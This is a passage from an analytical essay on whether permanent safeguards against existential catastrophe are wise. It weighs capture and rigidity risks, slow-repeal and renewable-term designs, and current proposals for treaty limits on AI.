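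Alarms are nevertheless the most promising of the three when people have time to respond. Telescopes that give decades of warning of an impact let governments postpone building the dangerous part of the safeguard. A virus already spreading would leave only days or weeks, so the force that responds would have to exist in advance, which again raises the problem of who controls it.

### Is doing nothing any safer?

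Defenders can reply that tyranny is a danger with or without a safeguard. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if the yearly chance of entering a state that nobody can leave stays fixed, the world will eventually enter one. Supporters of entrenchment therefore want to put permanent protections against tyranny in place before it arises.

The cumulative-risk argument does not establish whether a permanent tyranny or a permanently safe free society will come first. Suppose that each century there is a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent tyranny and a 0.3 percent chance of a free society that is permanently safe from tyranny. If nothing else intervenes, the world has a one in four chance of eventually ending in tyranny. Doubling both chances would bring the outcome sooner without changing those odds. A safeguard that locks out tyranny is therefore worth creating only if its total chance of being captured,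 at its founding or later, is lower than the chance of tyranny if people wait.

Caplan thinks waiting is usually better. In his 2008 chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), he warns those who want countries to unite against global threats that "unification itself is the greater threat". He notes that many countries which did nothing in particular about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich, while several that waged total war on it starved. But humanity cannot recover from extinction the way a country can recover from a bad decade of economic policy. Caplan's advice also reflects his view that, apart from nuclear war, most of the catastrophes in the book are no more likely to kill his readers than air travel. With risks that low, even a small chance of capture would outweigh a safeguard's benefit. If the risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, a safeguard that removed most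 of it would be worth having even if its chance of capture were several percent.

A Cato Institute essay against world government adds that people harmed by its policies would have nowhere to go, whereas people in a world of separate states can leave a bad one. Caplan's dilemma depends on the same fact, because the existence of rival countries weakens a tyranny. Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post, answered that some form of world government is inevitable, and that one planned democratically would be safer than one that grows out of conquest. Another reader, James, replied that politicians already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave.

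AI strengthens both sides of this exchange. If a small group could use it to take over a leading country and then the world, rival states would no longer offer the protection that Caplan relies on, and waiting would become more dangerous. But AI would also make it easier for that group to take over a safeguard. A ban on anyone, including the enforcers, making their own power irremovable would avoid much of this difficulty, because many countries could uphold it separately as long as several of them remained strong enough to resist the others. If one country became dominant, the ban would last only as long as that country chose to obey it.

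## How could a permanent safeguard fail through rigidity?

Even if nobody seizes a safeguard and honest people run it as its founders intended, its rules can make a disaster worse. People can then change the rules of an ordinary institution, but if the founders have entrenched the rules, the flaw remains. Engineers and researchers who study floods and nuclear accidents have documented several ways such flaws arise.

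### A rule that forbids the remedy

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which was meant to limit fallout and slow the arms race, forbids nuclear explosions in outer space. But a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large comet that astronomers spot a few months before impact. This problem is manageable today because members can amend the treaty, leave on three months' notice or, in an emergency, ignore it. If the drafters had entrenched the ban and created a body able to stop any launch that breached it, that body would have to stop the mission to deflect the comet.

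Japan's history shows why the freedom to drop a rule can matter. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts that Japan's rulers suppressed guns almost completely while the country was largely closed to foreigners. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed. A world government would have no outsiders to fear, but it would still face comets and new diseases. If a natural pandemic were killing most of the people it infected, a permanent ban on engineered viruses might rule out a vaccine that spread from person to person.

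### Robust yet fragile

Some rigid designs are vulnerable because they fit the dangers their designers expected so well. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle model a forest as trees on a square grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, and sparks land in some places more often than others. Carlson and Doyle had a computer plant trees one at a time, each where it would add most to the expected harvest. The resulting forest had many gaps that acted as firebreaks where sparks were common, and large unbroken stands where they were rare. After an average spark, living trees still covered more than 90 percent of the grid.

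A forest with firebreaks laid out for the expected pattern of sparks withstands those sparks far better than a randomly planted one. But if the pattern changes, fires reach the large stands, and a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through. Researchers call such systems "robust yet fragile".

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Suppose a forester has 1,000 trees, half in the west and half in the east, and can divide them into 50 blocks. If 98 percent of sparks land in the west, the best plan is roughly 44 small blocks there and six large ones in the east. An average spark then burns about 13 trees, compared with 20 if all the blocks were the same size. If sparks later land equally often on both sides, the tailored plan loses an average of 47 trees per spark, while equal blocks still lose 20.

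Founders of a permanent safeguard would have to choose all its protections at the start, based on their own estimate of where threats will arise. They might station inspectors at the kinds of laboratory that look dangerous today and leave other places almost unwatched. Carlson and Doyle describe a common engineering remedy, which is to accept lower performance in return for more protection against surprises. They warn that their forest-fire model does not realistically represent any particular system. It shows that tuning a system to expected threats can make it fragile to others, but not how fragile a given treaty or agency would be.

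### Protection that invites exposure

In 1964 the Bangladeshi village of Char Jabbar got new levees, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and the flood killed about 6,000 people. The geographer Gilbert White had warned in the 1940s that heavy reliance on flood defences could backfire in this way, which researchers now call the levee effect.

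*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared four areas along Bangladesh's Jamuna River, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. Population density rose faster where protection was stronger. In the 2017 floods, about three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one. The better protected of two towns also had the higher death rate. But these rates amount to only about nine deaths across all four areas, so chance could easily explain the gap. The researchers also urge caution because the areas differed in literacy and other ways.

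There is better evidence that levees attract building. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues used records of thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use data. They found that after a levee was built, development on the protected land accelerated more than in the surrounding counties. Official rules can encourage this. According to an Army Corps of Engineers official interviewed in *Unnatural Disaster*, once a levee meets the standard of the national flood insurance programme, floodplain management behind it ends, and people build as though the floodplain were gone.

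Levees can still be worth having. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, but prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied. That average matters a great deal for floods because people elsewhere survive to help rebuild. A safeguard against existential catastrophe should be judged only by its effect on the very worst events, so one that made those more likely would not be worth having even if it prevented every smaller disaster.

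Suppose a world health authority stopped every dangerous outbreak for 300 years. Governments might close vaccine factories and hospitals might stop training for epidemics, leaving people unprepared for the first virus to get past the authority. An entrenched rule doesn't force anyone to become careless, but people have little reason to pay for a second protection when everybody believes the first is unbreakable.

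### Layers that cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and depend on each other so closely that trouble spreads before operators can understand it. Small failures will occasionally combine into a large one. Safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts that can interact.

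The political scientist Scott Sagan found many such interactions in the history of American nuclear forces. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* retells some of them, relying on Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where sources disagree. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was in fact a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun and were starting down the runway when a car raced out from the command centre to stop them.

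In a more troubling case, a safeguard against false alarms could have caused a convincing one. The United States had three ways to check that its early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland, was still working: a direct radio link, an alarm that detected nuclear explosions, and a B-52 bomber that relayed messages from the air. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying nuclear weapons, caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base. Only the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. Phillips points out that a nuclear explosion there would have cut off both radio channels and triggered the alarm, just as a Soviet attack would have.

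In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might make the sites less secure. Any new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also relax because they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of people relying on colleagues to notice trouble. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, yet it crashed, apparently because engineers had installed some switches upside down. Norman adds that conscientious workers defeat safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors.

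Aircraft engines show how a backup can add danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine stops on one flight in 10,000 and catches fire badly enough to destroy the aircraft on one flight in 10 million. An aircraft with one engine is lost on about one flight in 10,000. With two engines, either of which can keep it flying, it is lost on about one flight in 4.8 million. A third engine raises the risk to about one in 3.3 million, because the added risk of fire is greater than the reduction in the risk of all the engines stopping.

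How often extra layers do harm is uncertain. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) simulated three effects that Scott Sagan described. Infiltration made security fall as managers hired more guards, and shirking made the fall worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause a fall. That result assumes that managers hire guards without adding capacity to supervise them. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much depends on such assumptions. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards protect nothing. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, overall protection reaches about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly.

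### One flaw in every copy

On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the American bomber force lost contact with the air defence command and, through it, with three early-warning radar stations. The lines were supposed to have independent backups, so it seemed that either the Soviet Union had attacked or every line had failed by coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The crew of a bomber already flying near Thule then radioed the stations and learned that there had been no attack. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

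Systems with the same design can share a flaw even when they share no equipment. In June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its main and backup guidance units ran the same software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, a rocket that gained speed more slowly. Ariane 5's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store, and both units shut down almost at once. The software's success on Ariane 4 was a misleading guide to how it would behave in new conditions.

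Safeguards themselves can spread such a flaw. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew it within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The AI-enforced institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have the same weakness, because any mistake in the original would be in every copy. If the founders had also removed every outsider's power to alter the system, nobody could correct the mistake as CrowdStrike's technicians did.

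### The price of standing still

An institution could avoid many surprises by halting philosophical and technological progress, so that its AI systems would never face a case its founders had not considered. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge in *AGI and Lock-in* that, depending on when progress stopped, this could prevent the civilisation from "leaving Earth before its doom", when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

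On Ord's estimate of natural risk, a supervolcano or an asteroid would almost certainly end a society frozen at roughly today's level of technology long before the Sun did. An AI civilisation could live through such disasters on nuclear power. A society could also wait to freeze itself until it could deflect asteroids and live around other stars. But it would first have to develop a great deal of dangerous technology, and its leaders would have to judge correctly that they needed nothing more.

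A temporary halt would be much less risky, since millions of years would be enough to settle other solar systems. The danger is that people could not end the halt. After a long ban, few people might know how to restart the research, and an entrenched ban would forbid them to try.

### How much can designers avoid?

Defenders of entrenchment can answer that a rule forbidding one narrow class of acts would not require stagnation, because people could still develop vaccines, telescopes and spacecraft.

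Narrowness helps less with the other problems. The ban on nuclear explosions in space is already narrow, yet it could still forbid an explosion needed to prevent a catastrophe. If nobody can amend a rule, its drafters have to be confident that no future emergency will require the forbidden act. That confidence is reasonable for releasing a virus able to kill everyone, but not for setting off a nuclear explosion in space. A narrow ban can also make people careless, as levees do, or depend on software that has the same flaw in every copy.

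Safety engineers can also point to long declines in accidents as evidence that Perrow was too pessimistic. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s. Ferdous and colleagues note that flood deaths in Bangladesh have fallen significantly since 1974 relative to the area flooded, and cite research that credits better warnings, education and experience. Even Scott Sagan concludes, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the American forces did better than anyone should have expected. He blames their problems on "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

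Most of this progress came from finding and fixing faults. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash. Bunn reports that mock attacks on nuclear sites have been very useful because they expose weaknesses that managers then fix. Ding and colleagues think later laws may have reversed the rush to build behind American levees. The founders of a permanent safeguard could use such methods before entrenching it. Afterwards, a drill might still find a fault, but nobody could correct it if it lay in the entrenched part.

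Variety is a partial defence against shared flaws. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the model forest among many owners, each of whom planted to suit their own interests. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest stayed robust against the expected sparks and was not very fragile when their pattern changed. Similarly, countries could protect themselves with several detection systems made by different companies and based on different principles.

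Whether variety helps depends on how the safeguards fit together. If ten systems each have a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw per century, and any one of them can stop a deadly virus, people are safe unless all ten fail. But if each system guards a different country and a virus released anywhere would kill everyone, the chance of at least one flaw is 9.6 percent per century. With one shared design, the risk would be 1 percent, because all ten systems would fail together or not at all.

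Varied, overlapping systems give only limited protection if nobody can replace those that fail. If each has a 1 percent risk of permanent failure per century, a single system lasts 10,000 years on average, and ten independent ones last about 29,000 years before the last one fails. Lasting a million years on average would take about 10^43 systems. If people could restore any failed system by the start of the next century, two would be enough.

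## Can fixed limits be combined with the power to revise them?

Founders who want a firm rule and a way to correct it can choose which parts to fix, for how long, and how much agreement a change should need. Any such design can be judged by whether the total risk stays bounded, whether people can repair a mistake, how hard the safeguard is to capture, and what happens if an unforeseen danger arises.

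### Fixing only the procedure

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) suggests an institution that only an endorsed procedure can change. Such an institution could enforce a ban on engineered viruses. Its founders would entrench only the procedure for changing the ban, such as a vote of all adults after a year of open debate. The enforcers would obey a change made by such a vote and resist one made through a coup, a bribe or a hacked computer. If a majority voted to lift the ban in 2300, the enforcers would let laboratories engineer viruses.

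This design protects people from usurpers, but its protection against viruses is only as good as the voters' decisions. The enforcers would also have to judge whether a vote was genuine, for example if an AI system had talked most voters into their opinions. Finnveden and colleagues concede that the design might need some of the same methods as locking in particular values.

The procedure for revising limits can itself be flawed. Norwegian women could not vote in 1814, so if the drafters of that year's constitution had made only its voting rules permanent, they would have excluded women from voting forever. A rule of one vote per person would fail if people could copy themselves as software, because whoever made the most copies would win.

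This design comes closest to what MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake.

### A few fixed prohibitions

Founders could instead entrench a short list of forbidden acts and leave everything else to ordinary law. Germany's 1949 constitution works roughly like this. It rules out any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, and legislators have amended the rest more than 60 times. But its last article lets the German people replace the whole document by free decision.

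A short list covers only the dangers on it, so revisable institutions would have to deal with all the others.

Countries also cannot make a list permanent by treaty alone. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty may end it at any time if they all consent, even if it has no exit clause (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). To survive a unanimous change of mind, a ban would need something stronger than law, such as an AI enforcer.

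### Terms that lengthen

Some limits could expire unless people renew them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes this for major new laws and institutions, with a set term such as 20 years. The term could also be an amount of computation, since AI might cause a great deal of change within a few years. He thinks such terms suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, including what rights to give AI systems.

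Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, about as long as national constitutions have typically lasted. MacAskill gives a more encouraging precedent in Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones opened after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

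Short terms are a poor way to guard against a permanent danger. If each renewal has a 1 percent chance of failing, a ban with 20-year terms has a 61 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically none of lasting a million. Suppose instead that the first term lasts five years and each later one is twice as long, provided that a review finds the ban working. The ban then has an 84 percent chance of lasting a million years. This resembles lock-in escape velocity, but people can still stop the process at every renewal.

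But as the terms lengthen, mistakes take longer to repair. The eleventh term would last 5,120 years, and people who found a flaw early in that term would have to live with it until the end. If the founders capped the terms at a century, the chance of failure at each renewal would again have to stay below about one in 95,000 for the ban to reliably last a million years.

Founders could reduce the danger of a lapse by having the ban continue after each review unless people vote to end it. A deadlocked parliament would then leave the ban in place. But inaction would also preserve a bad ban, which expiry dates are meant to prevent.

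### Slow repeal

The main objection to all such designs is that people who want a limit gone can also use the power to revise it. A general who wants a forbidden weapon can use the amendment procedure just as a scientist who has found a mistake can.

Supporters of revision reply that requiring delay and wide consent hinders misuse much more than it hinders honest correction. A good reason for changing a rule should still be good in 25 years, and it should persuade people with different interests. A panic, a bribe or one leader's popularity seldom lasts that long or sways such a wide range of people.

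Suppose the virus ban can be repealed only if an assembly of governments, a scientific academy and a panel of citizens chosen by lot all approve, wait 25 years, and approve again with new members. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a faction with bad motives has a 10 percent chance of winning any one body's vote, while reformers with good reasons have a 90 percent chance.

If one body could repeal the ban in one vote, the reformers would be nine times as likely to succeed as the faction. Under the slow procedure, the faction's chance is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the reformers' chance is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. If the bodies vote every 25 years, the reformers will succeed on average about 56 years after the first vote. The faction can also keep trying, but its chance of succeeding is about four in a million per century. Even if every wrongful repeal were fatal, the risk would be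 within the million-year limit of one in 95,000 per century.

These figures hold only if the six votes are independent. If all three bodies took advice from the same AI system, and that system had a one in 10,000 chance per attempt of working for the faction, the risk would be about 40 times too high.

Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for relaxing a limit on AI, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve. But opponents of a change may abuse the procedure too, for example by staging AI accidents to keep a limit that is no longer useful. If all three bodies had to approve a repeal, these opponents would need to control only one to block it. If any two bodies could approve a repeal, honest reformers would succeed on the first attempt 94 percent of the time, but the faction's chance would rise to about one in 1,300, roughly 300 times too high over a million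 years.

A faction that cannot repeal the ban may try to weaken it by cutting its funding or redefining "virus". Founders would therefore have to apply the slow procedure to the budget and the key definitions too.

Governments are most tempted to drop a safeguard when the danger is greatest. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear power has signed, therefore requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and keeps it bound for as long as it is fighting a war.

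Slow repeal is useless against a comet arriving in six months. The three bodies would need a separate power to permit one named act, such as a single nuclear explosion in space, without repealing the ban. That power is easier to abuse than the slow procedure, so the founders would have to require each exception to be narrow and short.

### Putting off steps that nobody can undo

When an act is irreversible, people can postpone it until they know more. The clearest case is the ban on interstellar travel that Jordan Stone wants. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks few governments would object, because they see such travel as a distant prospect.

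He also suggests limits that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept these more easily because they give up nothing today, but whoever was ahead when the trigger came would gain the most by ignoring it.

Delaying settlement is easy to reverse, and it requires fewer powers than a ban on viruses because a large launch is much harder to hide than a small laboratory. But one group might leave early, and waiting also prolongs the risks of staying on Earth. If those risks total 0.1 percent per century and settlement would remove them, a delay of 1,000 years would add about one percentage point to the total risk. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance that settlement ends in disaster by more than that.

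### Comparing the designs

| Design | Does total risk stay bounded? | Can people repair a mistake? | How hard is capture? | What if nobody foresaw the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Only if voters keep choosing safety | Yes, unless the procedure is at fault | Hard by force, easier by persuasion | Voters can respond |
| A few fixed prohibitions | Only for the dangers listed | Not within the list | Depends on who interprets and enforces the list | Ordinary law has to cope |
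| Terms that lengthen | Only if renewals become ever safer | Yes, but more and more slowly | Each renewal is an opportunity | Changes may have to wait for the next renewal |
| Slow repeal | For a million years, if the bodies are independent | Yes, over decades | Very hard, unless one cause sways every body | Too slow without emergency exceptions |
| Delaying irreversible steps | Only for those steps, and only while everyone waits | Yes, at any time | Little power to seize, but one defector is enough | People have more time to discover it |

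None of the designs passes every test, but founders can combine them. They might make two or three prohibitions slow to repeal, give most other rules renewable terms, and postpone settlement until the bodies agree. The emergency power would then be the weakest part and need the closest supervision.

### Current proposals for limits on AI

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

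The proposal has no end date, and it doesn't specify who would decide on the expected revisions. It also includes no first limit, inspector or penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A movable limit can still bind a company if somebody else moves it, so this is too harsh on the principle. But the criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because the companies might end up moving their own limits. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, so it could be close if researchers are right that this oversight is weakening.

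A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to evaluate and verify the risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

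In these reports, the year is a deadline for writing the framework, and Guterres does not say how long it should last or how it could be amended. He does favour adaptation, saying in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) that the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself". He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

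Draft treaties are more specific. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations and has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift the ban once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

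The draft makes details easier to change than principles. A technical body could adjust thresholds and definitions unless an Executive Council vetoed the change. The body would need this power just to keep the limit on computation equally strict, because the computation required to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years of that trend, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft also restricts the research behind this trend.

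Amendments to the main text would need the consensus of the Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its advanced chips, and others could still sabotage or attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

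This makes it hard for one government to escape the ban. But the two founding governments could abolish it together in a single decision, with no waiting period, and both might be tempted to do so at the same time. Requiring a second vote several years later would reduce that risk.

Finke proposes a much shorter commitment, a five-year limit on computing power. During that time, a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

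Finke also examined the exit terms of eight major agreements on weapons and the environment. The terms dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave early, and none stated the conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. Stating those conditions in advance helps honest reformers by defining the case they must make, but it also gives lobbyists a specific target.

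If negotiations broke down, Scher and colleagues' ban would stay in force, while Finke's limit could lapse after five years. Keeping the ban is safer if one lapse could be fatal, as Scher and colleagues believe it would be with superintelligence. Finke's approach guards better against a badly chosen limit. Countries could combine the two by keeping the ban in force until they agreed to change it and giving the new organisation five years to publish its conditions for relaxing the ban.
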